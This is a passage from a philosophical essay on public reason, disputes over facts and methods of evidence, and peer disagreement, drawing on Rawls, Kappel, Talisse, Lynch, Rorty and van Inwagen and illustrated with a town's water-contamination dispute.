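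This relieves private citizens of much of the burden that Wolterstorff describes, though a legislator whose only reason is "God forbids it" will have no reason left after translation. Reports of fact are usually easy to translate. If a priest tells a council that half his congregation fell ill after drinking from a well, the council can investigate without sharing his faith.

### Facts that stop counting when people reject them

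Political arguments that appeal only to shared values often depend on facts. Patrick Henry and James Madison, for example, both valued civil peace but disagreed about how to get it. In 1784 Henry wanted Virginia to pay for teachers of Christianity, arguing that Christian knowledge restrains vice and preserves the peace. Madison denied that an orderly society needed an established church, and he knew that Pennsylvania had prospered without one.

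Rawls says that public justification appeals to "ascertainable evidence and facts open to public view". In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he allows appeals to widely accepted beliefs, common sense, and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". But as Jønch-Clausen and Kappel (2016) point out in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*, he never explains when science counts as uncontroversial or why it deserves this special status. He also doesn't say what to do when common sense and science conflict. *Public Deliberation, Public Reason, and Concern for Truth* (2025) recounts how Laura Ingraham, an American television host, dismissed a lack of supporting clinical trials by saying that scientists "want a double-blind controlled study" on whether the sky is blue.

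If "controversial" means that many citizens disagree, a well-supported finding no longer belongs to public reason once enough people reject it. Tobacco companies could then have made it improper for lawmakers to cite the evidence that smoking causes cancer by keeping the public dispute going, without having to convince anyone that smoking was safe. If the word means that experts disagree, the finding remains part of public reason, but officials will be giving some citizens reasons that those citizens reject.

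In *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, Kappel (2017) examines this problem by imagining a society split into Affirmers and Deniers. The two groups have the same values and would choose the same policy if they agreed about one fact, but after long debate each is certain that the other is wrong. Real disputes are less clear-cut, though some come close. In 2014, 35 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that there was no solid evidence of global warming. In 2010, 66 per cent of people in the European Union worried about genetically modified food, although Kappel says that no regulator or scientific study had documented significant risks.

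Kappel thinks a policy is legitimate only if people can recognise it as legitimate even when they think it mistaken. Both sides of a disagreement must be able to identify the policy, it must have a better than random chance of being correct, and the losing side must have some reason to comply. He considers eight ways of choosing the policy and finds a problem with each.

| Choose the policy that fits | Problem |
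|---|---|
| The truth about the disputed fact | The groups disagree about what the truth is |
| What a fully rational person would believe | Each group thinks its own view is the rational one |
| Any view that someone could hold after careful inquiry | Both views may qualify, so no single policy stands out |
| The highest option on which both groups' rankings converge | With two options and opposite rankings, there isn't one |
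| Only the facts that both groups accept | It ignores the fact on which the right policy depends |
| A majority vote on what to assume about the fact | The losers can deny that the majority is competent to judge |
| What the experts say | The groups disagree about who the experts are |
| Whatever view elected politicians think fit | The policy may have no connection with the truth |

Rawls's clause about science amounts to the fifth proposal if "controversial" means controversial among citizens. Setting a fact aside often favours one side, even though it sounds neutral. A government barred from mentioning global warming when it plans its sea walls will build much the same walls as one that denies it.

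Kappel concludes that none of the eight methods works in every realistic case, though different methods may suit different disputes. The fourth works better than his example suggests when people are not certain of their views, because they may then support the same policy despite disagreeing about the facts. Suppose a town can spend $200,000 on a filter that would prevent $5 million of harm if a chemical in its water is dangerous. Affirmers are 90 per cent confident that it is, and Deniers put the chance at 10 per cent. Even on the Deniers' figure, the expected harm is $500,000, so both groups should want the filter. They would disagree about buying it only if the Deniers put the chance below 4 per cent.

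In *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* (2021), Kappel argues that a factual claim belongs to public reason if and only if the experts in the relevant, well-functioning scientific institutions agree on it. He calls his defence of this rule dogmatism because he insists on the rule while conceding that some rational and well-informed people may not accept it.

Others try to make science easier for citizens to accept. Bellolio (2019), in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism*, borrows the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's idea that science is an improved form of everyday reasoning, so people who rely on everyday reasoning already have some reason to rely on science. Badano and Bonotti, in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, argue that science fits public reason better if reasons need only be accessible to others, not shared by them. Under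 this weaker requirement, people must be able to assess a reason by common standards but need not agree with it.

Kappel's rule is the best answer to which facts officials should use. It would have kept the tobacco companies from blocking policy by publicly disputing the facts. But the rule depends on which institutions count as "well-functioning", and a citizen can reasonably ask how anyone knows that an institution does. Officials can answer by showing who paid for the research, how the researchers checked it and what happened to those who disagreed.

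### Whether officials owe citizens a justification of the facts

Some liberals think officials have to justify only the values behind a law, because disputes about facts matter less than disputes about values. Harry Brighouse argues that a change in moral beliefs, unlike a change in factual beliefs, may change a person's identity. Andrew Lister says that a law based on a disputed theory of supply and demand does not raise the same concern as a law based on a doctrine of salvation.

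Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, replies that this would let a president refuse to act on climate change because he thinks it is a hoax, and liberals could not object to his reasons. He also argues that factual beliefs can be central to people's identities. Christianity depends on the claim that Jesus rose from the dead, and in the United States a person's view of climate change has become a sign of political allegiance. His abortion example is weaker. He says that opponents in that debate may have the same values but classify the fetus differently. That may be true, but no experiment could show whether a fetus is a person, so we can learn little from the example about disputes over evidence.

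His better argument is that coercive laws depend on facts as well as values, whether or not anyone's identity is at stake. For centuries the Catholic Church supported its claim to political power with a decree in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave the popes dominion over the Western Roman Empire. Scholars then showed that someone at the papal court had forged it in the eighth century. People could still believe that everyone should respect ancient decrees, but this one no longer gave them any reason to obey the Pope. Anyone the Church had ruled on the basis of the decree was entitled to ask whether it was genuine.

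Officials must also justify the values behind their policies, but they sometimes hide those values by appealing only to facts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many leaders said that they were following the science. Scientists could estimate how far closing schools would slow the virus, but those estimates couldn't determine how to weigh the life of a ninety-year-old against a lost year of schooling. In *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries*, Badano argues that the duty to follow public reason extends to scientific advisers because value judgments are an unavoidable part of science. For instance, advisers deciding how much evidence justifies a public warning must judge how bad a false alarm would be.

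The other objection is that factual disputes are easy to settle, because there are experts to ask. Alan Montefiore remarked that nobody calls an astronomer biased for ignoring the Flat Earth Society. Lawrence Torcello says it is never reasonable to disregard expert opinion in favour of non-expert opinion.

Bellolio answers that citizens increasingly disagree about whom to trust. He adds that Rawls's idea of a reasonable citizen is mainly political. Someone who thinks the earth is flat can still obey the law and treat other people as equals. Such a person is not necessarily a worse reasoner than his neighbours. Neil Levy argues that people on both sides of the climate dispute defer to sources they believe are knowledgeable and well disposed towards them, and that those who accept the science have been luckier in their sources.

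These points show that people who reject the science are owed a justification, but Bellolio is less clear about what would count as one. He says that governments need not accommodate fringe views, but also that everyone deserves factual justifications "they could reasonably be expected to accept". If what people could reasonably be expected to accept depends on what they already believe, a committed sceptic can block almost any policy. It is better to read the standard as depending on the evidence, because the sceptic then has a way to expose a real mistake. He is entitled to see the evidence and to have serious objections answered, but he cannot veto the policy.

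### Testing beliefs from other people's perspectives

The philosopher Catherine Elgin asks more of people than Rawls does, since her standard covers the beliefs they use in their own thinking as well as the reasons they offer in politics. Larson, in *Responsibility to Reflect*, sets out her "Epistemic Imperative", which she models on Kant's categorical imperative. It tells people to reason only from beliefs and principles that they could defend in a community of epistemic equals. She reaches it in three steps:

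1. Accept a claim only if you think that everyone could accept it.
2. Find out whether it does look acceptable from other people's perspectives, because it is easy to assume that everyone thinks as you do.
3. Support it with reasons, as a member of a legislature would, because a majority's agreement shows only that a claim is popular.

In Larson's example, Theodore reads a book about Clifford the Big Red Dog and concludes that dogs can grow more than twenty feet tall. His friends ask how he knows and explain that a children's story is a poor source of facts about dogs. The belief seemed reasonable to him, so he could not have discovered his mistake by asking himself whether it seemed reasonable.

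Larson applies this standard to democracy. People absorb many beliefs from their families and surroundings and cannot say why they hold them, which makes those beliefs hard to discuss. When told that their reasons are inadequate, responsible citizens reflect on them and may consult an expert. But Larson doubts that a believer who consults a religious official and repeats the official's reasons has made them his own. Larson contrasts this believer with someone who has read the scientific studies and done some experiments herself.

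Few people who believe in germs have done any experiments, so a rule against relying on other people's reasons would exclude most of their scientific beliefs too. Clifford's rules for testimony are more practical. A person who cannot explain a chemist's claim can still explain why she trusts the chemist, and this should count as a reason of her own.

Elgin's second step also depends on whose perspectives people consult. Someone who tests a rumour only on members of her own party may find that it looks acceptable to all of them. She would learn more by testing it on a well-informed person who would prefer it to be false.

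### Whether acceptability tracks evidence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, public reason aims at neither consent nor truth. Rawls says that when citizens vote in accordance with public reason, the resulting law is reasonable and legitimate, but not necessarily true or correct. This is sensible for a vote on how to balance liberty against equality, but public decisions also depend on facts, such as whether a town's water is safe.

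Agreement is evidence for a claim only if people would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. If a town's residents would believe their water was the purest in the county whether or not it was, their belief is not evidence that it is.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed when a majority is worth trusting. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question of fact, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each person's chance is 40 per cent. If they have all relied on the same post, their votes are not independent, and the majority may be little more likely to be right than a single voter.

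So acceptability reflects the evidence only when people have some competence, get their information from separate sources and are willing to be persuaded. Some philosophers, including Robert Talisse, therefore look to shared norms of good reasoning instead of shared political values. Elgin's test is still useful for finding objections. If the plant engineer rejects a reading because the meter was broken, he gives everyone a reason to doubt it, even if he loses the vote.

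### What the resident may ask the town to do

Rawls's duty of civility barely applies to the resident. She is a private citizen, and a dispute about one waterworks is unlikely to involve constitutional essentials or basic justice. If the duty instead covers every use of political power, it applies when she asks the council to dismiss the manager or to make every household pay for a new plant. She would appeal to the value of protecting people's health, which her neighbours already share. But she lacks a factual reason they can assess, because none of them can check what the stranger wrote.

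She can ask for an independent test on grounds that even the manager could accept, since the test might clear him. She may also tell the people in the hall that clean water is a gift from God. On Habermas's view, the council would have to give a reason such as public health when it orders the test.

If the test finds contamination and the council raises everyone's bills to pay for fixing it, the council owes an explanation to residents who think the contamination is a hoax. It should publish the results, name the laboratory and answer serious objections, but it can act without their agreement. If the test finds nothing wrong, the council may likewise rely on the result even if the resident and half the hall refuse to believe it. Before the test, her accusation would still have been only 36 per cent likely even if everyone in the hall had found it acceptable, because they would all have been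 relying on the same stomach cramps and the same post.

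## Whether people who disagree can share standards of evidence

People sometimes disagree about methods as well as results. Hardly anyone at a town meeting would dispute that laboratory testing is the way to find out whether water is safe. But one member of a school board may trust geology about the age of the earth while another trusts the Book of Genesis, and neither will persuade the other by offering more evidence of a kind the other discounts. Philosophers call this deep epistemic disagreement, meaning disagreement about which basic methods or sources lead to truth in some domain. Telling both sides to follow the evidence then does not give them a common standard.

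### Talisse's argument from belief to democracy

Rawls looked for common ground in political values. The American philosopher Robert Talisse looks for it in what people commit themselves to by believing anything at all. His argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who believes a claim takes it to be true, and so expects it to fit the best reasons and evidence. A rational believer therefore responds to evidence, gives her reasons when someone asks for them, and in doing so exchanges reasons with other people.
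2. Anyone who sees herself as believing in this way is committed to supporting the institutions that make the exchange of reasons work best.
3. Liberal democratic institutions make it work best. They include freedom of speech, the press, association and conscience, and protection for critics, dissidents and whistle-blowers.
4. So every rational believer is committed to supporting liberal democracy.

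Talisse supports the first step with examples of admissions that sound absurd. It would be equally odd for the resident to say that she believes the waterworks is guilty but has no idea what its competent defenders say, or that she believes it but loses every fair argument about it with people who know the subject. She would not be contradicting herself, but she would give her listeners a reason to think she should reconsider.

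In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), Charles Sanders Peirce described a man who settles his opinions by clinging to whatever he already thinks. Peirce predicted that this would not work for long, because the man would meet people who think differently, and it would occur to him that their opinions might be as good as his. Cheryl Misak turned Peirce's ideas into a political argument in *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000). She argued that if a true belief is one that would stand up to all further experience and argument, then anyone who wants true beliefs, including moral ones, has to take other people's experience seriously and so can't silence them.

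The argument from a person's own reasoning to institutions for everybody is weaker than it looks. A ruler might listen to a few frank advisers and censor everyone else. Talisse could answer that the ruler can't tell in advance which of the people he silenced knew something he needed to hear, as each engineer did in Joshi's dam case. That is a good reason not to censor widely, but it doesn't show that the ruler must let people vote.

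### A believer who expects to learn nothing from the debate

Jønch-Clausen and Kappel are willing to grant that Talisse's argument is sound. They object that some reasonable people could still reject it, so it does not justify liberal institutions to everyone. Their example is Steve, a devout and intelligent man who responds to evidence and gladly explains his reasons. Steve thinks that a holy book, interpreted in a certain way, is a highly reliable source on many subjects. He belongs to a large network of people who agree with him and exchange reasons with one another, but they are a minority in their country. News programmes and political debates leave out the evidence he considers most important.

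Steve may reasonably doubt that this debate will improve his beliefs. He thinks that most of the participants are overlooking the best source, and that listening to them constantly might confuse him about things he now sees clearly, so he rejects Talisse's third step. He need not think that his opponents are stupid. An atheist surrounded by people like Steve could reason the same way.

Talisse's absurd-sounding admissions do not embarrass Steve, because they are about competent opponents. He would worry if he kept losing arguments to scholars of his own tradition. But losing to someone who refuses to open the book worries him no more than losing to someone who refuses to look at the readings would worry a chemist.

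Jønch-Clausen and Kappel explain the case by distinguishing formal norms from substantive ones. Formal norms require people to aim at truth and respond to evidence, without specifying what counts as evidence. Substantive norms specify which sources or methods are good for a particular question. For example, one substantive norm is that the methods of evolutionary biology are reliable on the origin of life, and another is that the Bible is weighty evidence on that question and may outweigh other sources. Steve and a biologist can both follow every formal norm while accepting opposite substantive ones.

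A small calculation shows how much the formal norms leave open. Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, both think there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the water is contaminated. They then read a post saying it is.

- Ann thinks the writer gets such questions right nine times in ten. For her, the post is nine times as likely if the water is contaminated as if it is clean, so her odds become 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent.
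- Ben thinks the writer does no better than a coin toss. For him, the post is equally likely either way, so he stays at 20 per cent.

Both readers have responded correctly to the post, given what they think of its writer. They can settle their disagreement by looking up how often the writer has been right before, because they agree that this is a good way to judge him. Steve and the biologist may not share any such test.

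Talisse replies that even if some people's faith does not rest on evidence, such beliefs are a tiny part of what anyone believes, so these people still spend most of their time responding to reasons. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel answer that a few central beliefs can influence many others, including a person's views on abortion or gay rights. Talisse also says that people mostly share methods outside morality and religion, and that moral disputes usually contain factual questions that those methods can help answer. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel agree that opponents in the abortion debate can investigate whether banning abortion makes unsafe abortions more common, but they doubt that the answer would change the mind of someone who thinks God has declared life sacred from conception.

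The philosopher Philip Kitcher complains that it is arbitrary to accept scientific methods on most subjects but reject them on subjects that seem similar. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel reply that this is not arbitrary for someone who thinks the subjects differ. A person who believes that God specially created living things has a reason to treat biology differently from plumbing.

Someone who accepts a standard of evidence in one field but not in another still has to say where the border lies, and the same findings often matter on both sides of it. For example, geologists who date rocks and engineers who plan the storage of nuclear waste rely on the same kind of radioactive decay. Someone who trusts the engineers but not the geologists needs to explain the difference. He may be able to, and other people can then examine his explanation.

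Jønch-Clausen and Kappel also make it very easy to reject an argument reasonably. On their account, which they take from Talisse's own writing, a person does so if she has considered the argument and has reasons against it that seem good to her. By that standard, people could reasonably reject almost any argument for any institution. Steve also has reasons to support free speech. If the government could close channels that spread error, it would probably close his, and free speech does not oblige him to watch the others. But these reasons might disappear if his faith gained a majority, so they are not the lasting commitment that Talisse wanted to find in every believer.

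### Lynch's Challenge Argument

Many disagreements about methods end when people find another method they share. Two hunters who disagree about whether a certain kind of print comes from a coyote or a dog may ask an older hunter they both trust. In *Truth and Freedom*, the philosopher Michael Lynch considers cases where people have no such shared method. He uses "epistemic principle" for any claim about what it is reasonable to believe, including claims about which methods are reliable. Such a principle is fundamental if every defence of it has to assume that it is justified. One likely example is the principle that sense perception is reliable, since anyone who has her eyes tested must use her senses to learn the result.

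His Challenge Argument runs as follows:

1. To defend a principle against a challenger, you have to give him a reason for it. It must be a reason that he could recognise as one if he knew his own principles and reasoned consistently from them.
2. Any evidence you offer for a fundamental principle relies on that same principle.
3. A challenger who doubts the principle cannot recognise such evidence as a reason.
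4. So you cannot defend a fundamental principle against a challenger by offering evidence that it is true.

The argument is about giving reasons rather than having them. Lynch allows that a small child may be justified in trusting her eyes before she can give a reason for doing so. Alston, who argued that people lack control over their beliefs, thought that a circular argument could justify its conclusion. But Lynch and Silva say in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* that such arguments troubled him.

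Ranalli and Lagewaard (2025), in *Desacordos profundos (Parte 2)*, survey philosophers' responses to this kind of circle. Their example is Marco, who grew up trusting the Bible about the age of the earth, and Marie, who grew up trusting science. A relativist says that each belief is justified by the standards of the person who holds it. But then, when they argue about whether Marco's belief is justified, he means only that it meets his standards, and she means only that it fails to meet hers. They are not contradicting each other, though they certainly think they are. Jonathan Matheson holds instead that fundamental principles are justified if they are true and meet their own standards, so Marie may be justified while Marco is not, even though both argue in a circle. This is more plausible than relativism, but as Lynch says, it won't help Marie persuade Marco.

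The same difficulty can arise for one person. Lynch imagines Descartes adopting a new fundamental principle on Tuesday. If Descartes cannot explain the change by a reason he would have recognised on Monday, he finds it hard to see the change as rational.

People who cannot agree on how to establish the facts will find it hard to agree on what to do about them, and they cannot sensibly vote on which methods are reliable. Lynch therefore says that a democracy needs a "common currency" of epistemic principles before anyone votes. Kappel, in *The Problem of Deep Disagreement*, agrees that the problem is practical, though he describes it differently. According to *Rationally irresolvable disagreement*, Feldman has suggested that both sides can resolve a deep disagreement by suspending judgment. Suspending judgment would end a quarrel between two individuals, such as Marco and Marie, but a school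 board would still have to choose a textbook.

### Whether real disputes go that deep

Lynch's main example, creationism, may not fit his definition. *Rationally irresolvable disagreement* reports Thirza Lagewaard's objection that the standard examples of deep disagreement involve derived principles, which people hold because of other principles, rather than fundamental ones.

The physicist Alan Sokal made a similar point in a *New York Times* debate with Lynch, which Why Evolution Is True's *How can we justify science?* (2012) quotes at length. Sokal says that fundamentalist Christians accept the same core principles as everyone else. They rely on their senses, and they would weigh evidence on a jury much as other people do. They then add the principle that one particular book is infallible. Others may ask whether this principle is compatible with the core ones, for instance by asking who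 wrote the book, how long after the events it was written, and whether it contradicts itself.

Sokal seems right about most real disputes. People come to trust a scripture through their parents, their teachers and their own reading, and anyone can ask ordinary questions about how reliable these are. Lynch can reply that Marco ranks scripture above science on certain subjects, so any scientific evidence against his ranking comes from a source he already ranks lower. Shared core principles therefore do not guarantee that he and Marie will agree, but they let Marie ask questions that Marco has reason to take seriously by his own standards.

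Robert Fogelin, who introduced the idea of deep disagreement, was more pessimistic. *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning* recounts that he distinguished it from cases where someone is merely "dense or pig-headed", and held that in a deep disagreement "the conditions for argument do not exist". Perhaps people with entirely different ways of understanding the world do disagree like that. But Marco and Marie can at least agree about what the Bible says, what a fossil looks like and what it would mean for one of them to be wrong.

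### Choosing methods for an unknown world

If we cannot use evidence to defend basic methods against a determined challenger, we might use practical reasons. One obvious reason is that science helps us build bridges and cure diseases. Jerry Coyne, the biologist who writes Why Evolution Is True, thinks science needs no further justification. His example is smallpox, which people eradicated with inoculation, not prayer. Lynch agrees that this is the right sort of reason but thinks it is not enough, because hardly anyone rejects the science used to build bridges. His opponents reject science only on a few subjects, such as the origin of life, where they think another source is better.

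Lynch therefore proposes a game. He models it on Rawls, who had asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know what place in society they would occupy. In Lynch's version the players choose methods of inquiry for a world called Parallel Earth:

- They decide which methods to privilege, so that schools teach those methods and public bodies rely on them, for instance in awarding research grants.
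- They know that Parallel Earth looks just like our planet and that they will live there when the game ends.
- They do not know what social position or education they will have there.
- They do not know which methods will be reliable there.

Since the players can't argue that a method is reliable, they have to choose on other grounds. A method that only an inner circle could use would be a bad choice, because a player might end up outside it. *Choosing epistemic methods* (2013), which summarises an earlier version of the game, lists four features that players would want in a method: it can be used repeatedly, it can be adapted to different problems, its results can be judged in public, and people in general can use it. Lynch thinks observation and experiment do well by these standards. In *After the Spade Turns* (2016) he calls his approach "epistemic contractarianism".

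The rules let players reason as they normally do, provided they do not argue that one method is more reliable than another or favour a method because of their upbringing or religion. This is meant to answer the objection that circularity returns because players need some method of reasoning in order to play.

The four features don't settle the choice on their own. A printed manual of astrology could have all of them, since anyone could buy a copy, apply its tables to any problem, and get the same horoscope as everyone else. The better reason to choose observation and experiment is that people can use them to discover that the manual's predictions fail. Players who don't know which methods work should want, above all, a way to find out. Lynch comes close to this reason when he says that the chosen methods should be open to public revision.

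Lagewaard (2021), in *An agonistic response to deep disagreement*, doubts that the game is realistic or desirable. She argues that actual citizens know their positions, and that rules about which reasons count may exclude people whose reasons already get too little attention. She prefers an "agonistic" approach, which treats conflict and diversity as valuable and does not aim for consensus.

She is right about the danger. A council that counts only instrument readings may ignore residents of a poor street who have complained for years that their water smells. But their complaint reports an observation, which an official can check by smelling the water. The council should keep its public methods and apply them to more people's reports. Valuing conflict may also help the council treat the residents with respect, but the council still has to decide whether to buy a filter.

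### Whether someone with a private source should play

Marco has an obvious reason to refuse, because he is sure that scripture is reliable and the game requires him to choose methods as if he did not know this. Rawls's players set aside facts such as their wealth because those facts would tempt them to favour themselves, but a method's reliability is the most relevant fact about it. Marco could complain that Lynch's game is like asking a patient to choose a treatment without considering whether it works.

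Lynch's answer is moral. *Choosing epistemic methods* quotes him as saying that people who treat each other as "autonomous judgers worthy of equal respect" must exchange reasons even about their most basic methods. So Marco has a reason to play the game if he thinks his fellow citizens are his equals and should not have to live under rules based on a source they cannot check. Many religious people think so, often on religious grounds. Someone who believes the faithful should govern everyone else does not accept this, and the game gives him no reason to change his mind.

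Marco may also have a selfish reason to play. If scripture can decide what schools teach, a rival church may gain control of the schools and teach his children its own interpretation. Like Steve's reasons for supporting free speech, this reason is weak for a believer who is confident of staying in the majority.

Scripture might not lose the game. *Why Evolution Is True* objects that everyone can appeal to religious dogma too, and a holy book is available to the public. But scripture differs from measurement in how people can resolve disagreements. If two thermometers give different readings, people can check the temperature with a third. When people find different doctrines in the same chapter, they can reread it, and scholars may be able to tell them what its words originally meant. But if they still disagree about what God requires, they usually have to choose between authorities, and an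 outsider has no way to tell which is right.

Private sources also differ in whether other people can check their results. Suppose a man in the town claims he can sense contaminated water with a hazel rod, and that nobody else has the gift. His neighbours could set out ten sealed buckets, one of them contaminated, and ask him to find it. If he were guessing, he would have a one in ten chance of succeeding once, and a one in a thousand chance of succeeding three times running with fresh buckets. If he is as confident as he says, he should welcome the test. Passing it would give his neighbours a reason to listen to him, even though they could not use the rod or explain how it worked. If he says the rod fails whenever people are watching, he may go on believing in it, but he has given them no reason to.

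Nobody can use buckets to test a claim about the soul or the will of God. The players in the game decide which methods schools and governments should privilege, and people who make such claims don't have to give them up. Lynch says that the players' reason for choosing a method is independent of whether the method is reliable. Marco could lose the game, accept the result as fair, and still think that the textbooks are wrong. So nobody can use the game to show, as Clifford wanted to, that people wrong others just by believing such things.

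### Rorty's claim that freedom comes first

Lynch concedes something to the American philosopher Richard Rorty by using democratic values to defend methods of inquiry. Talisse uses norms of belief to justify free institutions, but Rorty thought that free institutions need no such support. He wrote that if people take care of freedom, truth will take care of itself. In his view, a liberal society is content to call "true" whatever beliefs come out of free and open discussion.

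Rorty argued that nobody can aim at something she would not recognise on reaching it. He concluded that inquiry should aim at agreement, because we can be sure that nobody at present has any objections left to a belief but never that the belief is true. He kept the word "true" as a warning that some future audience may raise an objection nobody has thought of yet. He was also suspicious of the idea of objective truth because of its history. Lynch (2024), in *Truth over Democracy or Democracy over Truth?*, traces the idea's association with authoritarian rule back to Plato, who thought that those who know what is best for society should govern it.

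Lynch answers that knowing political truths does not give anyone the right to rule, since knowing more than other people does not by itself make someone their boss. He also denies that agreement is easier to recognise than truth. His *Truth as a Democratic Value* points out that it can be hard to tell whether people agree or are merely obeying "those with the guns". People can also aim at things they can only pursue indirectly. They seek happiness by looking for good relationships and satisfying work, and they seek truth by looking for evidence.

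To show that the aim makes a difference, Lynch imagines a community of "Twitbookians", who make only political claims that will please their allies. They talk constantly about facts and evidence but consult only sources their own side likes. Their opinions may change, but Lynch says they cannot make progress, because their only standard is approval. They also fail to respect their opponents as people who can make up their own minds for reasons. Lynch fears that citizens who followed Rorty would be a more inclusive version of the Twitbookians.

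That is unfair to Rorty, who wanted citizens to aim at greater honesty, patience and inclusiveness. The Twitbookians fail on all three counts, so he could criticise them without mentioning truth. He has more trouble explaining why these virtues matter on questions of fact. Suppose a town debates its water supply as freely and inclusively as possible, and everyone agrees that the water is clean, but it contains lead. Rorty can say that a future audience may object, but the lead will harm the town's children whether or not anyone does. People should listen to one more critic because she may be right, as Lynch says, and not just because agreement would be incomplete without her.

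Rorty's claim is more convincing as advice about what to protect. A town that jails whistle-blowers is unlikely to learn much about its water, even if its officials often praise the truth. But free discussion can also go badly wrong, as it did when tobacco companies paid to spread doubt about the harms of smoking. Lynch concludes that neither truth nor democracy comes first. People value open institutions partly because these help them find out what is true, and they value open methods partly because these suit free and equal citizens. Lynch accepts that this would not move someone who cared about neither truth nor democracy, and compares our values to a raft or a web, whose parts hold one another together without a foundation.

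### What opponents can still agree on

People may disagree about methods less than they think. Lynch notes research suggesting that ordinary Americans of both parties would support many of the same policies but increasingly see the other party's supporters as untrustworthy and reliant on bad sources. He thinks this perception is harmful even where it is mistaken, because people who believe their opponents use unreliable methods will distrust their opponents' experts. It is therefore worth finding out what a disagreement is about before deciding it is deep.

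| What people disagree about | Example | What they can usually share |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that people can observe or measure | Whether there is lead in the water | Tests that others can watch and repeat |
| Which authority to trust | Whether to believe the regulator or a campaigning doctor | Questions about each one's record and means of knowing |
| Whether a special source outranks ordinary methods | How old the earth is | Public methods for schools and official decisions, with private belief left free |
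| A question that no observation could settle | Whether a fetus is a person | Consistency, honest reasons and a fair way to decide |

People who disagree about which authorities to trust may still share a standard of evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman describes students in two communities, one that accepts evolution and one that distrusts it. The students may all follow the same sensible rule of believing recognised authorities unless there is evidence against them, yet reach opposite conclusions because their communities recognise different authorities. To resolve their disagreement, they can start with Clifford's question of whether an authority had any means of finding out. This may not settle the matter, because a student who has learned to distrust biologists may also distrust the evidence of their success.

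The formal norms apply to every row of the table. They rarely settle a dispute, but they give people grounds to criticise a partisan who accepts a source when it helps her side and rejects it when it does not. Both Steve and the biologist can make this criticism, and either could deserve it.

People can also agree on a practice without agreeing on why it is good. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". A religious parent and a secular one may both want schools to teach science, one because it reveals God's work and the other because it is the best guide to the world. Such agreements leave details open, which makes them easier to reach but also easier to abuse, because whoever fills in the details can favour one side.

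The resident and the plant engineer do not have a deep disagreement. The resident trusts laboratories in general and doubts this one because the waterworks pays it. They could decide together who will take the samples, which two laboratories will test them, and what result would count as contamination. They should do this before anyone tests the water, when neither knows which side the result will favour. They would then be in something like the position of Lynch's players, but without having to imagine another planet. If the resident later rejects the result, her neighbours can remind her that she helped choose the test, and ask what she has learned about it since.

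## What an informed opponent's disagreement requires

People who share methods and evidence can still disagree. Two economists may accept the same statistics and methods yet disagree about whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. Each then knows that someone capable has studied the same material and reached the opposite conclusion. Clifford wanted people to withhold judgment when their evidence is insufficient, and an able opponent's dissent may be a sign that the evidence is insufficient.

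### Van Inwagen's challenge

Critics of religion often quote Clifford's principle but seldom apply it to anything else. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything* (1996), observes that many philosophers think Marxism and Freudianism are nonsense, yet he knows of none who accuses Marx or Freud of breaking the principle. If people applied it consistently, he thinks, it would condemn far more than religion. His challenge runs roughly as follows:

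1. Learned, intelligent and honest people disagree about political questions, such as whether capital punishment deters crime. (Astrology is different, because it has no defenders of this kind.)
2. These opponents know the same evidence and arguments, and are equally good at judging them.
3. If the evidence adequately supported one answer, it would bring most of them to accept that answer.
4. So the evidence does not adequately support either answer, and anyone who believes one of them breaks Clifford's principle.

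Philosophers face the same difficulty. Van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. David Lewis, a philosopher he greatly admired, understood every argument he could offer for this view and still rejected it. Van Inwagen remained confident, and his best guess was that he had some insight he could not communicate to Lewis. But anyone who counts such insights as evidence has to allow that religious believers may have them too.

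Van Inwagen claims only to have shown that most people would find Clifford's principle awkward to live by, not to have refuted it. The third step is the easiest to doubt. Able people sometimes resist good evidence, as the Vienna doctors did when Semmelweis told them to wash their hands. But someone in a dispute needs a reason to think that her opponents are the ones resisting, and a private insight is a poor reason. Lewis could have claimed an insight of his own, and an outsider who knew only that each man felt sure of his insight would have no reason to side with either.

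### The case for moving towards a peer's opinion

An epistemic peer is someone who is about as well informed on a question as you are, and about as likely to be right. On the conciliatory view, a peer's disagreement should make you significantly less confident. The best-known version is the equal weight view, that you should give your peer's opinion the same weight as your own. On the steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your opinion, or most of your confidence in it.

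Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view with a horse race. You and a friend, whom you consider just as good a judge of races, watch a close finish. You think Horse A won and she thinks Horse B did. Suppose you were entitled to be 70 per cent confident that you were right. You would then be entitled to the same confidence after every such disagreement. After twenty of them, you would be about 95 per cent confident that you had been right more often than she had, and you could conclude that you were the better judge. It is absurd that you could reach this conclusion without learning who won any of the races, just by comparing your opinions with hers and favouring your own.

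The view needs some refinement, because people do not have to take every answer seriously. If you work out that your share of a restaurant bill is $28 and your friend says $280, you should not think the two answers equally likely. Elga's rule is to ask how likely you would have thought you were, before doing the sum, to be right if the two of you disagreed in this way. Most people would say that when a friend's answer strikes them as crazy, the friend has probably made a mistake. You may also give your friend's answer less weight if you know that she cannot think straight in hot weather and the day is hot. But you may not discount her answer on the grounds that your own calculation shows she is wrong, since that calculation is what she disputes.

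Some philosophers accept that this leads to widespread scepticism. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* reports that Jonathan Matheson is willing to accept the sceptical consequences of the equal weight view even in everyday disagreements, where it is hard to tell who is better placed. Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position that plenty of able philosophers reject. Its defenders therefore seem bound to lose confidence in it. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025) describes the reception of conciliatory views as largely negative, with critics arguing that they rest on false principles or violate true ones.

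### The case for the original evidence

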